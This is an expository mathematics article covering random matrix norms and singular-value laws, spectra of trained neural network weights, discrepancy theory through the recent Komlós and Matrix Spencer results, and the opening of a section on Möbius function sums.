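By the Bai–Yin law, the norm of an n-by-n matrix divided by $\sqrt{n}$ tends to 2 as n grows, if the entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite average fourth power. The norm of a large m-by-n matrix with such entries is close to $\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of random signs, the norm varies by only a few tenths from one matrix to the next.

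The condition on the fourth power is needed because a matrix's norm is at least as large as its largest entry. If the chance of an entry above x falls off like $x^{-3}$, the variance is finite, but the largest of a million entries is typically around 100, which exceeds 63.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes all the singular values together. For a large m-by-n matrix with m ≤ n and independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ, they fill the range between

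$$\nu_- = \sigma(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+ = \sigma(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m}),$$

and the proportion near a value ν follows the density

$$P(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi m \sigma^2 \nu} .$$

For a square matrix, the graph of this density is a quarter of an ellipse. In the example with 1,000 rows, half of the singular values are below about 26 and hardly any exceed 63. The singular values of a matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns lie between 32σ and 96σ, so there is also a gap between zero and the smallest one.

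A slight bias in the entries can push one singular value out of this range. If each sign is +1 with probability 55%, its mean is 0.1. The matrix is then the sum of a random part, with norm about 63, and a matrix whose entries are all 0.1, with norm 100. Their sum has norm about 110. In general, a mean of μ produces an outlying singular value near nμ + 1/μ, but only if μ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, which here means more than 51.6% plus signs. At 51.5%, the largest singular value shows no clear trace of the bias, but adding up the million entries would reveal it, because the total would be about thirty standard deviations from zero.

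### Sums of matrices and the extra logarithm

The net argument used the independence of the entries. In many applications the entries depend on one another, but the matrix is still a sum of independent pieces. Let $X = \sum \varepsilon_k H_k$, where the $H_k$ are fixed symmetric d-by-d matrices and the $\varepsilon_k$ are random signs. The role of the variance now falls to

$$\sigma^2 = \Big\| \sum_k H_k^2 \Big\| .$$

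The matrix Khintchine inequality says that the average norm of X is at most $\sqrt{1 + 2\lceil \log d\rceil}\;\sigma$, with natural logarithms rounded up. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square-root rule with matrices in place of numbers. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the matrix Bernstein inequality from a version of it. For independent symmetric matrices with mean zero and norm at most R, the usual form of Bernstein's bound is

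$$P(\|X\| \ge t) \le 2d\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2/2}{\sigma^2 + Rt/3}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the norm of the sum of the average squares. This is the formula for ordinary sums multiplied by d, and overcoming that factor costs a logarithm. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of random signs, it gives a bound of about 160 with 99% certainty. The net argument's bound has no logarithm, but at this size its larger constant makes it worse.

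The logarithmic factor in the Khintchine bound is needed for some random matrices but not for others with the same σ. One example is a symmetric matrix of random signs with 1,000 rows. Another is a diagonal matrix of the same size, where each diagonal entry is an independent sum of 1,000 random signs. Both have a σ of 31.6 and a Khintchine bound of 122. The norm of the sign matrix is about 63, while the norm of the diagonal matrix is about 108, the largest of its 1,000 sums in absolute value.

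The diagonal pieces commute, so the order in which we multiply them doesn't matter. To see why this is the worst case, we can replace the random signs with independent normal variables and look at the average trace of a high power of X, which controls its largest singular value. Expanding $X^4$, for example, gives products of four pieces, and only products whose pieces match in pairs have a nonzero average. There are three ways to pair the four positions: 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, or 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The last is called a crossing pairing. All three contribute equally if the pieces commute, but the crossing one contributes almost nothing for the symmetric random matrix.

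As the power grows, pairings without a crossing become a smaller share of all pairings. Fourteen positions have 135,135 pairings, of which only 429 have no crossing. In general, 2p positions have at most $4^p$ pairings without a crossing, and the 2p-th root of $4^p$ is 2, the constant in $2\sqrt{n}$. The number of all pairings grows much faster, and when p is near log d, which is about what the proof needs, that growth produces the factor $\sqrt{\log d}$.

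Bandeira, Boedihardjo and van Handel (2021), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities and Free Probability*, found a condition under which the logarithm disappears. For normal coefficients, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\|X\| \le 2\sigma + C\, v^{1/2}\sigma^{1/2}(\log d)^{3/4},$$

where C is a constant and v is the largest standard deviation of any weighted sum of the entries of X whose squared weights add up to 1. So the average norm is essentially at most 2σ once v/σ is much smaller than $(\log d)^{-3/2}$. The entries may be dependent, and most of them may be zero. For the diagonal matrix, v equals σ and the logarithm stays. For the symmetric matrix, v is only $\sqrt{2}$, so the correction becomes negligible as d grows. At d = 1,000, however, it is still about 28 times the unspecified constant C, so the theorem says little about a matrix of that size.

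Tatiana Brailovskaya and Ramon van Handel extended the result in 2024 to general sums of independent matrices, provided that each piece is small enough. *Derandomizing Matrix Concentration Inequalities from Free Probability* (2026) takes up the task of finding outcomes that satisfy these sharper bounds without random choices. (Whether well-chosen signs can always do better than random ones for matrices is the subject of the Matrix Spencer conjecture.)

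The logarithm is unavoidable in some applications. A computer can estimate the product $AA^{\top}$ by sampling columns of A at random and averaging their contributions. If A is the n-by-n identity matrix, each contribution is a large diagonal matrix. The estimate is then badly wrong until every column has been drawn at least once, which takes about n log n draws.

### Checking the norm of a given matrix

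We can check whether any given matrix satisfies a typical-case bound on its operator norm, because computing the norm takes polynomial time. Standard methods take time proportional to $n^3$ for an $n \times n$ matrix, so for large $n$ the check takes much longer than reading the matrix's $n^2$ entries.

A simple family of certificates shows how more computation gives tighter bounds. For any p, the 2p-th power of the norm is at most the sum of the 2p-th powers of all the singular values. With p = 1 this is the Frobenius bound. The sum of the squared entries of $M^{\top}M$ gives the case p = 2, and repeatedly squaring $M^{\top}M$ before taking this sum doubles p each time. For a typical 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of signs, whose norm is 63, the bounds are as follows.

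| Matrix multiplications | Proved upper bound on the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 (Frobenius norm) | 1,000 |
| 1 | 211 |
| 2 | 104 |
| 3 | 77 |
| 4 | 68 |

Each matrix multiplication takes about a billion steps by the ordinary method, while computing the Frobenius norm takes about a million. All the numbers are integers, so a computer that keeps every digit makes no rounding errors.

In *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi (2026) considers the full calculation too computationally demanding to repeat while training a large language model. The alternative is power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn, rescaling it each time. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Each round takes only a few operations per matrix entry, and one round per training step can be enough because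 the weights change slowly.

Power iteration never overestimates the norm of a matrix, so it can't establish an upper bound by itself. It converges slowly when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, as in a random matrix, and quickly when one singular value is much larger than the rest.

Other norms can be much harder to compute. For example, finding the best total in the game of reversing rows and columns is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every table.

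### What the spectra of trained networks look like

Before training, the weights of a neural network are usually independent random numbers, so the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of its weight matrices well. There is no reason to expect this fit after training, and comparing a trained matrix's singular values with the law shows how far the matrix has moved from a random one.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison for many image-recognition networks. In small or old networks, such as LeNet5, most singular values formed a random-looking bulk, with a few large ones outside it. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum had a heavy tail. The number of singular values above a given size fell slowly as that size increased, roughly following a power law, with no clear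 boundary between bulk and outliers. The stable rank dropped, although the matrices kept their full rank.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports how the spectrum of a large layer in a miniature AlexNet changed with batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. With batches of 1,000, the spectrum stayed close to that of a random matrix. Smaller batches produced outliers, though the bulk of the spectrum still roughly followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. Even smaller batches gave the bulk a heavy tail, and with batches of 5 the matrix lost much of its rank.

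In language models, the result depends on the type of matrix. Each attention layer has query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another; a value matrix, which produces the numbers to be summed; and an output matrix, which processes the sums. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 in *Small Singular Values Matter*. The query matrices had the clearest outliers, and in the Pythia and Llama layers they studied most closely, the key and value matrices also had outliers. The output matrices' singular values were almost all within the range expected for a random matrix.

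The outliers matched patterns in the data. Staats and colleagues compared each singular direction with the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied. In a BERT layer with 768 dimensions, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the random range and was much lower for those inside it. Two random directions would typically overlap by about 0.04. In BERT and Pythia, removing singular values did the most damage when they came from outside the range. Some of the important ones were unusually small. Llama's key and value matrices are not square, so the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a gap between zero and the smallest singular value, but several singular values lay inside that gap.

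A larger study found that the heavy-tail description doesn't fit all layers. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 2 language models through training and examined released versions with up to 32 billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, had begun to form a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens onwards, these spectra developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which matched neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law. The feed-forward layers stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse as the models improved. Martin and Mahoney had speculated that all large, well-trained networks would have heavy-tailed weights, but in these models that describes only the feed-forward layers, and at best roughly. Borodin and colleagues note that other model families may differ.

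Some matrices are much further from random. The last matrix of a language model, called the unembedding, turns the model's internal numbers into scores for possible next tokens. According to *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026), this matrix has a stable rank of about 15 to 20 in models with 3 billion parameters. A random matrix with 50,000 rows and 3,000 columns, plausible dimensions for such a model, would have a stable rank of about 1,900. *Metis* (2025) likewise reports that a few singular values account for most of the sum of squares in the key and feed-forward matrices it examined.

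An outlier can come from the arrangement of the entries or from a few very large entries. To tell these apart, we can shuffle the entries at random, which destroys their arrangement but preserves their sizes. If an outlier survives, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes it to size alone. However, an outlier caused by a non-zero mean would also survive, just as shuffling the all-ones matrix changes nothing. Normally no outliers remain, and the shuffled matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes an exception in a very long training run, where a large outlier survived the shuffling just before the network's performance on new data collapsed.

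Networks that compute the same function can also have different spectra. In many networks, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing any output. The incoming matrix then has one enormous row and therefore a large outlier in its spectrum. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) objects on these grounds to measures that use only the weights. Conversely, a network can change while its singular values stay nearly the same. Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 further on specialised text, such as mathematics, and found that restoring the original singular values afterwards did not change the model's quality. The additional training had mainly rotated the singular directions.

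### Which bounds still hold after training

The estimate $\sigma(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$ remains useful for the attention-output matrices that Staats and colleagues measured. It fails for matrices with large outliers, whose true norm can be several times the estimate. The net argument doesn't apply to trained matrices because their entries aren't independent.

The Frobenius bound holds for every matrix, and it exceeds the true norm by a factor of exactly the square root of the stable rank. That factor is about 16 for a random 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, but only about 4 for the unembedding matrices with stable ranks of 15 to 20. The structure that makes the typical-case bound fail for these matrices therefore also makes the Frobenius bound tighter.

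We can also compute the norm of a trained matrix. This norm bounds how much the matrix stretches any vector, but the bound may be far too large for the vectors that actually occur. Emadi measured this for attention scores, which determine how strongly one position draws on another. A score has the form $x^{\top} M x' / \sqrt{h}$, where M is the product of the query and key matrices, h is the size of an attention head, and x and x′ are vectors of length about $\sqrt{d}$. Its size is therefore at most $\|M\|\, d/\sqrt{h}$.

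The bound can be used to keep scores within the range of a number format. A common 8-bit format can't represent anything above 448, so a program has to scale the scores down before computing them. The usual method chooses the scale from the largest scores in recent steps. When Emadi loaded four trained models, that method had no recent steps to use, and scores exceeded the limit in every layer. Scaling based on the norm prevented this in all four models.

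Emadi used a limit much smaller than the worst-case bound, which is reached only when both vectors line up with the direction that M stretches most. The smaller limit is enough if the vectors point in random directions. For Llama-2-13B, where d is 5,120 and h is 128, it is 2.8% of the worst-case bound and covers all the scores in a text of 1,024 tokens, except with probability one in a million. This guarantee doesn't strictly apply to real vectors, because their directions aren't quite random. In Mistral-7B, their squared length within the subspace that the key matrix uses was typically about 1.5 times what random directions would give, and 3.7 times in the first layer.

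Even so, the limit was far too cautious. During 100 calibration steps on Llama-2-13B, the worst-case bound was about 2,200 times the largest score observed. Emadi's limit, at 3% of that bound, was still 65 times too large. The scaled scores therefore used only 0.5% of the available range, and the coarse rounding lowered accuracy on a set of science questions to 28.7%, compared with 32.6% for the usual method. Setting the limit from the observed scores instead raised accuracy to 32.7%, still without any overflow, but gave up the theoretical guarantee.

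## Choosing the signs: discrepancy theory

So far the signs have come from coins, rounding errors or trained weights. If we can choose them ourselves, a single sum is easy to control. With n equal terms, alternating plus and minus leaves at most one term uncancelled. Balancing many sums at once with the same signs is hard. Quanta Magazine's *‘Huge Breakthrough’ in the Math of Imbalance* (2026) gives the example of dividing trivia players into two teams that are equally strong in every category.

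Suppose a table has a row for each sum and a column for each sign, with entries $a_{ij}$. Its discrepancy is

$$\operatorname{disc}(A) = \min_{x \in \{-1,1\}^n} \; \max_i \Big| \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \Big| ,$$

the size of the largest row sum under the best choice of signs. In the classic case the columns stand for points and the rows for sets of points, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if set i contains point j and 0 otherwise. A small discrepancy then means that we can divide the points into two groups so that every set is split almost evenly.

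### Spencer's theorem

Suppose a table has n rows, n columns and entries of size at most 1, and each column is given an independent random sign. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the chance of any row sum reaching t in size is at most $2n\,e^{-t^2/2n}$. This is below 1 once t exceeds $\sqrt{2n \ln 2n}$, so some choice of signs keeps every row sum within that bound. For n = 1,000 the bound is about 123. Random signs often do little better. In the earlier example of a diagonal matrix, the largest of 1,000 sums of 1,000 signs was about 108.

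In 1985 Joel Spencer removed the logarithm by proving that every such table has a choice of signs that keeps all n row sums below $6\sqrt{n}$. Efim Gluskin independently found the same result in the Soviet Union, with a different constant. Spencer's bound grows more slowly than $\sqrt{2n \ln 2n}$, but it is smaller only when n is above about 33 million.

The proof compares two choices of signs with nearly the same row sums, rather than showing that a random choice is good enough, because for many tables a random choice almost never is. József Beck introduced this method, which is called partial colouring because each round gives signs to only some of the points. For large n, one version of the first round goes as follows.

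1. For each of the $2^n$ sign patterns, record every row sum, rounded to the nearest multiple of $6\sqrt{n}$. A row's standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{n}$, so its rounded sum is 0 for about 99.7% of patterns or more. Such a predictable number carries very little information, about 0.03 bits on average. The whole record of n numbers therefore carries at most 0.03n bits, however the rows are related.
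2. A record with that little information must take some value with probability at least $2^{-0.03n}$. So at least $2^{0.97n}$ patterns share one record.
3. For any given pattern, at most about $2^{0.965n}$ patterns differ from it in 39% of the positions or fewer. This is less than $2^{0.97n}$, so two patterns x and y with the same record must differ in more than 39% of the positions.
4. Now take (x − y)/2. Its entries are 0 where the patterns agree and +1 or −1 where they differ. In each row, the sums for x and y are within $6\sqrt{n}$ of each other, so the row sum of (x − y)/2 is at most $3\sqrt{n}$.

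This gives signs to more than 39% of the points, and we repeat the argument for the rest. When s points remain, the standard deviation of a row is at most $\sqrt{s}$, but there are still n rows, so the record has to carry less information per row. The rounding interval must then be of order $\sqrt{s \log(2n/s)}$. Since s shrinks by a constant factor each time, round k adds at most a multiple of

$$\sqrt{n}\; (0.61)^{k/2} \sqrt{1+k}$$

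to any row. These costs add up to a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, because the logarithm only becomes large when few points are left. With the figures above the total is about $16\sqrt{n}$, and Spencer's more careful version brings it below $6\sqrt{n}$.

The argument shows that good signs exist but doesn't give a fast way to find them. Nikhil Bansal gave the first polynomial-time method in 2010. Later, simpler methods start with every value at 0 and move the values in small random steps, fixing each one when it reaches +1 or −1 and avoiding directions that would move a row's sum too far from 0.

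### Why no signs can do better

The parity signs from the coin-tossing examples give a table for which $\sqrt{n}$ is a lower bound. The table has one row for each of the 8,192 outcomes of 13 bits and one column for each subset of the bits, including the empty subset, whose signs are all +1. Because the parity signs are balanced and pairwise independent, any two different columns agree in exactly half of the rows, so the row-by-row products of their entries add up to zero. A square table of signs with this property is called a Hadamard matrix.

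Let H be an n-by-n Hadamard matrix with columns $h_1, \dots, h_n$. For any signs x, the squares of the row sums add up to

$$\|Hx\|^2 = \sum_{j,k} x_j x_k \, (h_j \cdot h_k) = \sum_j x_j^2 \, n = n^2 .$$

The cross terms vanish whatever signs we choose, so the average squared row sum is exactly $n$. At least one row sum therefore has size $\sqrt{n}$ or more, which is 90.5 here.

The same bound holds for sets, up to a factor of three. Choose a Hadamard matrix whose first row is all +1, and let set i contain the points where row i has +1, so the first set contains every point. The signed sum over row i is twice the signed sum over set i, minus the signed sum over all the points. If every set has imbalance at most D, then every row sum is at most 3D in absolute value, so D is at least $\sqrt{n}/3$.

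### Sets that overlap little

When there are many more points than sets, well-chosen signs can give a discrepancy far below the square root of the number of points. We start with every value at 0 and allow values between −1 and 1. As long as the number of unfixed points exceeds the number of sets m, we can change their values without changing the total in any set, because there are more unknowns than equations. We do this until a value reaches +1 or −1, fix that value, and repeat until at most m points remain unfixed. Partial colouring then gives a discrepancy of order $\sqrt{m}$, however many points there were. For 100 sets on a million points, this is a constant multiple of 10, while random signs would leave a set of half a million points with an imbalance of about 700.

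József Beck and Tibor Fiala used a similar argument in 1981 for families in which each point belongs to at most t sets. We ignore any set with t or fewer unfixed points. There are fewer remaining sets than unfixed points, because each remaining set contains more than t unfixed points and each point belongs to at most t sets. So we can keep moving the values while holding the totals of those sets at zero. When we start ignoring a set, its total is still zero and at most t of its points can still change, each by less than 2. Its final imbalance is therefore below 2t and, since it is a whole number, at most 2t − 1.

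This bound doesn't depend on the number of points or sets. Beck and Fiala conjectured that the true order is $\sqrt{t}$. *Decoupling via Affine Spectral-Independence* (Bansal and Jiang, 2025) proved this when $t$ is at least $\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of points. The remaining cases followed a year later from a more general result.

### The Komlós problem

In the early 1980s János Komlós conjectured that there is a constant C such that, for any vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions d, there are signs $\varepsilon_i$ for which every coordinate of $\sum \varepsilon_i v_i$ has size at most C.

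This would imply the Beck-Fiala conjecture. If each point belongs to at most $t$ sets, each column has length at most $\sqrt{t}$, and dividing the whole table by $\sqrt{t}$ gives vectors of length at most 1. It would also imply Spencer's theorem, apart from the constant, because a column of $n$ entries of size at most 1 has length at most $\sqrt{n}$.

Random signs can give a much larger sum than well-chosen ones. For n copies of one coordinate vector, random signs give a sum of size about $\sqrt{n}$, while alternating signs keep it to 1 or less. If d perpendicular unit vectors are oriented at random, then for any fixed signs the coordinates of their sum behave like independent normal variables, and the largest is about $\sqrt{2 \ln d}$. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly*, reports that a similar calculation led D. Hajela to conjecture in 1988 that for some vectors no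 choice of signs could make the sum smaller than order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

But there are $2^d$ sign patterns to choose from. If we treat the coordinates as independent, a given pattern keeps all of them between −1 and 1 with probability about $0.683^d$, so we expect about $1.37^d$ good patterns. This heuristic suggests that randomly oriented vectors aren't a counterexample, but it doesn't rule out specially arranged ones. Komlós had doubts about the conjecture too. "I was young and foolish when I made it", he told Quanta Magazine for an article published in August 2026, weeks before the proof.

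Spencer's partial colouring gave a bound of order log d. Each of its roughly log d rounds adds at most a constant to any coordinate, and this limit no longer shrinks from round to round. In 1998 Wojciech Banaszczyk improved the bound to order $\sqrt{\log d}$. The next improvement came 27 years later, when Bansal and Jiang reached the fourth root of log d, apart from a factor involving log log d. Ercan removed that factor in September 2026.

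Banaszczyk's method works backwards from a target box. At each step it finds a convex set of starting points from which adding or subtracting the next vector leads into the current set. If the last set contains zero, we can start there and follow the signs forward into the box. Banaszczyk showed that each set can keep at least half of the probability of a normal distribution, so the sets don't shrink to nothing. The original box must therefore contain half of that probability too, which requires a width of order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

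Later in September 2026, Guo, Fang and Lu proved the conjecture with $C = 3\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 7.52, in *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation* (2026). They credit an AI system, the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent, with finding the proof. The proof keeps Banaszczyk's backward steps but replaces the normal distribution with one that fits inside a box of constant width.

### An elementary proof

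Karingula and Lovett (2026) simplified the argument in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* and obtained C = 36. The mean of any probability distribution on a box lies in that box, so it is enough to find signs $\varepsilon_i$ and a distribution on $[-36, 36]^d$ whose mean is $\sum \varepsilon_i v_i$.

The proof starts with a mean-zero distribution P on this box that shares at least two thirds of its probability with a copy of itself shifted by 6v, for every vector v of length at most 1. The uniform distribution doesn't meet this condition. In 10,000 dimensions, if every coordinate of v is 0.01, the uniform distribution and its shifted copy overlap by only 0.02%, because the shift moves some probability out of the box in every dimension.

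Karingula and Lovett instead choose each coordinate independently, with a density proportional to $(36 - |t|)^2$, which falls to zero at the walls. Hollom explains that this works because, to a first approximation, a small shift by v changes the logarithm of the density by a sum of d independent terms with mean zero and variances proportional to $v_1^2, \dots, v_d^2$. The total variance is therefore proportional to the squared length of v, whatever the dimension. This use of square-root cancellation is the starting point for a theorem that holds for every set of vectors.

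The rest of the proof uses induction on the number of vectors. Let v be the last one.

1. **Split.** Make two copies of P, each with half the probability, and shift one by 3v and the other by −3v. Wherever they overlap, label the smaller amount of probability 1 and the larger amount 0. Label everything else 0. Any probability with label 1 sits at a point x for which both x + 3v and x − 3v were possible under P. The total with label 1 is half the overlap, so it is at least one third.
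2. **Apply the induction.** Treat the label as an extra coordinate. Splitting doesn't reduce the overlap for shifts along the other vectors, so we can apply the same argument to those n − 1 vectors. It gives signs for them, and a new distribution on the labelled points whose mean has moved by their signed sum. The remaining vectors are zero in the label's coordinate, so the mean label is unchanged. At least one third of the probability therefore still has label 1.
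3. **Move back.** Return all the probability to points of the original distribution, by steps of 3v or −3v. For label 0 there may be only one possible step. This part is at most two thirds of the total, so it moves the mean by av for some a between −2 and 2. The part with label 1 can go either way, and by dividing it suitably we can move the mean by any multiple of v from −1 to 1. Every a between −2 and 2 is within 1 of either +1 or −1, so we can make the total movement exactly v or −v.

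The resulting distribution lies inside the original box, and its mean is the signed sum of all n vectors. The label is essential because the induction may rearrange the probability drastically. Without the label, too little of the probability might still be able to move both ways.

Hollom gives a version with a constant of $18\sqrt{3}$, about 31.2, and Dahia has checked Karingula and Lovett's proof in the proof checker Lean. *Tighter Bounds on Komlós Discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) gives the best constant so far, 6.9013. Dmitriy Kunisky had already proved that C can't be below $1+\sqrt{2}$, about 2.41. If each point belongs to at most t of the sets, the new constant gives a discrepancy of at most $6.9013\sqrt{t}$, which is smaller than 2t − 1 once t reaches 13.

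The elementary proof doesn't give a fast algorithm, since n rounds of splitting can produce $2^n$ combinations of labels. Guo, Fang and Lu gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for constant discrepancy in *Vector Balancing in Polynomial Time* (2026). For n vectors in n dimensions, its running time grows like $n^{10}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Within weeks, Li had an algorithm with a discrepancy bound below 99. Akbas and Sra, also within weeks, had one with a bound of 37.54 and a running time that grows like $n^4$.

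Even that algorithm takes steps far too small for practical use, so Akbas and Sra add a simple alternative. It tries a few random choices of signs and returns one only if its sums are small enough. Any choice of signs gives an upper bound on the discrepancy of that table, which can be found by adding up the rows with those signs.

### Signs for matrices

The matrix version of Spencer's question is how small we can make the operator norm of $\sum x_i A_i$ by choosing signs $x_i = \pm 1$, given n symmetric n-by-n matrices $A_i$ with operator norm at most 1. Random signs give order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ by the matrix Khintchine inequality. According to the Matrix Spencer conjecture, well-chosen signs always achieve order $\sqrt{n}$. If the matrices are diagonal, the norm is the largest absolute value among n ordinary sums, and the conjectured bound is Spencer's theorem.

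Akbas and Sra proved the conjecture in August 2026 in *A Proof of the Matrix Spencer Conjecture*. They used a geometric form of partial colouring that goes back to Gluskin. For each round, it is enough to show that a sum with independent normal coefficients has a small norm with probability at least $e^{-cn}$, for a suitable constant c. A probability this small is enough because the number of sign patterns is also exponential in n.

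For diagonal matrices this is easy. Each diagonal entry stays small with constant probability, and the probability that all n stay small is at least the product of the separate probabilities. A general matrix can have a large norm even if all its entries are small. Akbas and Sra therefore simplify the matrix in steps, removing the off-diagonal entries of one row and column at a time. They prove that each removal raises a weighted version of the probability by at most a constant factor. After n − 1 removals the matrix is diagonal, and the combined factor is at most exponential in n. Later rounds, which have fewer matrices left than dimensions, need a more elaborate version of the estimate.

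Kathuria (2026), in *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy I*, independently found a different proof, using a random walk that also finds the signs in polynomial time. When the matrices are larger than n-by-n, the paper's bound grows at the best possible rate. With the stated constant of $10^8$, which Kathuria did not try to reduce, the bound is below the trivial value n only for more than $10^{16}$ matrices.

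A stronger conjecture, which replaced $\sqrt{n}$ with $\sigma = \|\sum A_i^2\|^{1/2}$, is false. For random signs, $\sigma$ plays the role of the standard deviation. It is never larger than $\sqrt{n}$ and can be much smaller. GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to the conjecture in May 2026, and Akbas and Sra (2026) published it in *An Algebraic Matrix Spencer Theorem*. Count Ex Machina (2026) also gives the construction in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*.

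The counterexample uses diagonal matrices, so we can describe it as a table. Let $n = 2^m$, and give the table one row for each pattern of m signs. In the first m columns, each row contains its own pattern divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Whatever signs we choose for these columns, one row has the same pattern, and its sum is $m/\sqrt{m} = \sqrt{m}$. The other n − m columns each have a single entry of $1/\sqrt{m}$, in different rows, so they can reduce that sum by at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. The discrepancy is $(m-1)/\sqrt{m}$, while σ is $\sqrt{1+1/m}$. With m = 20 and about a million columns, their ratio is 4.1, and it grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

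This doesn't contradict the Komlós theorem, which limits the lengths of the columns. Here the rows have length about 1, but the first m columns have length $\sqrt{n/m}$.

### Keeping every partial sum small

The Komlós theorem bounds the final sum but not the partial sums along the way. The strong Komlós conjecture was that, for vectors in a fixed order, some choice of signs would keep every partial sum within a constant bound. Kintali disproved it in September 2026 with a construction that Hollom explains.

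Suppose some sequence of vectors forces a coordinate to reach size $a$ at some moment, whatever the signs and starting point. Kintali inserts copies of such sequences between one another's steps, on separate coordinates, to make a longer sequence that forces two paired coordinates to reach $a$ at the same moment. Rotating the plane of each pair by 45 degrees then gives a single coordinate of size $\sqrt{2}\,a$.

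Each repetition multiplies the forced size by $\sqrt{2}$ but raises the dimension from $d$ to $2d^2$. A single vector in one dimension forces a size of 1/2. Starting from there, the construction needs 32,768 dimensions to force a size of 2 and $2^{63}$ to force a size of 4. So the forced size grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$, the same order that Hajela had expected for the final sum. The best known upper bound that depends only on the dimension is of order $\sqrt{d}$, and the true rate is still unknown.

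These sequences are extremely long, with up to about $e^{d^2}$ vectors. For shorter sequences of points and sets, all the partial sums can stay small even when each point must get its sign before the next one arrives. *Online Beck--Fiala Down to Logarithmic Sparsity* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2026) gives a randomised method for this. If each of T points belongs to at most t sets, and t is somewhat larger than log T, the method very probably keeps every imbalance at order $\sqrt{t}$ throughout. The order of the points must not depend on the method's random choices.

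### Structure that no signs escape

Paul Erdős asked whether some infinite sequence of signs f(1), f(2), f(3), …, each +1 or −1, can keep the sums f(d) + f(2d) + … + f(kd) within a fixed bound for every step size d and every length k. Alternating signs work for d = 1 but fail for d = 2, where every sign is the same.

We get a better sequence by dividing all factors of 3 out of k and setting f(k) = +1 if the result is one more than a multiple of 3, and −1 if it is two more. This sequence satisfies f(dk) = f(d)f(k), so for any step size d, the sum of the first N terms has the same absolute value as it does for d = 1. For d = 1, that sum equals the number of 1s in the base-3 form of N. It is at most 13 for N up to a million, whereas a million random signs typically give a sum of around 1,000 in absolute value.

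So chosen signs can keep these sums far below the square root, but they can't keep them bounded. Terence Tao proved in 2015 that for every sequence of signs and every bound C, some step size gives a partial sum larger than C in absolute value. The proof reduces the problem to sequences that respect multiplication, as the example does. It then shows that if the sums stayed bounded, the sequence would have to resemble a Dirichlet character, and that the sums grow in that case too.

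Before Tao's proof, even small values of C took considerable work to rule out. No sequence of 12 signs keeps all the sums within 1. For a bound of 2, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa showed by computer in 2014 that a sequence can have 1,160 signs but no more. A list of 1,160 signs is easy to check, but their original proof that 1,161 are impossible took up 13 gigabytes.

### The difficulty of finding the best signs

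Computing the discrepancy of a given family of sets is also hard in general. In 2011 Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved that, for families of about $n$ sets on $n$ points, it is NP-hard to distinguish those with discrepancy zero from those with discrepancy at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$.

The proof starts with sets of four points, where each point belongs to only a few sets. It is NP-hard to tell whether some choice of signs splits every set two against two, or whether every choice leaves a fixed fraction of the sets unevenly split. The proof then uses the rows of a Hadamard matrix to choose which small sets, sharing no points, to combine into larger ones. If all the small sets are evenly split, so are the larger ones. If a fixed fraction are unevenly split, the earlier calculation with squares shows that some larger set has an imbalance of order $\sqrt{n}$.

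Fast algorithms for Spencer's theorem find signs with imbalance of order $\sqrt{n}$ for every such family. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller order, even for families where perfectly balanced signs exist.

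## Sums of the Möbius function and the Riemann hypothesis

The signs of the Möbius function μ depend on prime factors, so nobody tosses them and nobody chooses them. As before, μ(n) is 0 if n has a repeated prime factor, and otherwise +1 or −1 for an even or odd number of prime factors. So μ(12) = 0, μ(30) = −1 and μ(1) = 1, because 1 has no prime factors. The running total is

$$M(x) = \sum_{n \le x} \mu(n) .$$

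| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The total stays small for much larger x.

| x | M(x) | Size of M(x) divided by √x |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | −23 | 0.23 |
| $10^6$ | 212 | 0.21 |
| $10^8$ | 1,928 | 0.19 |
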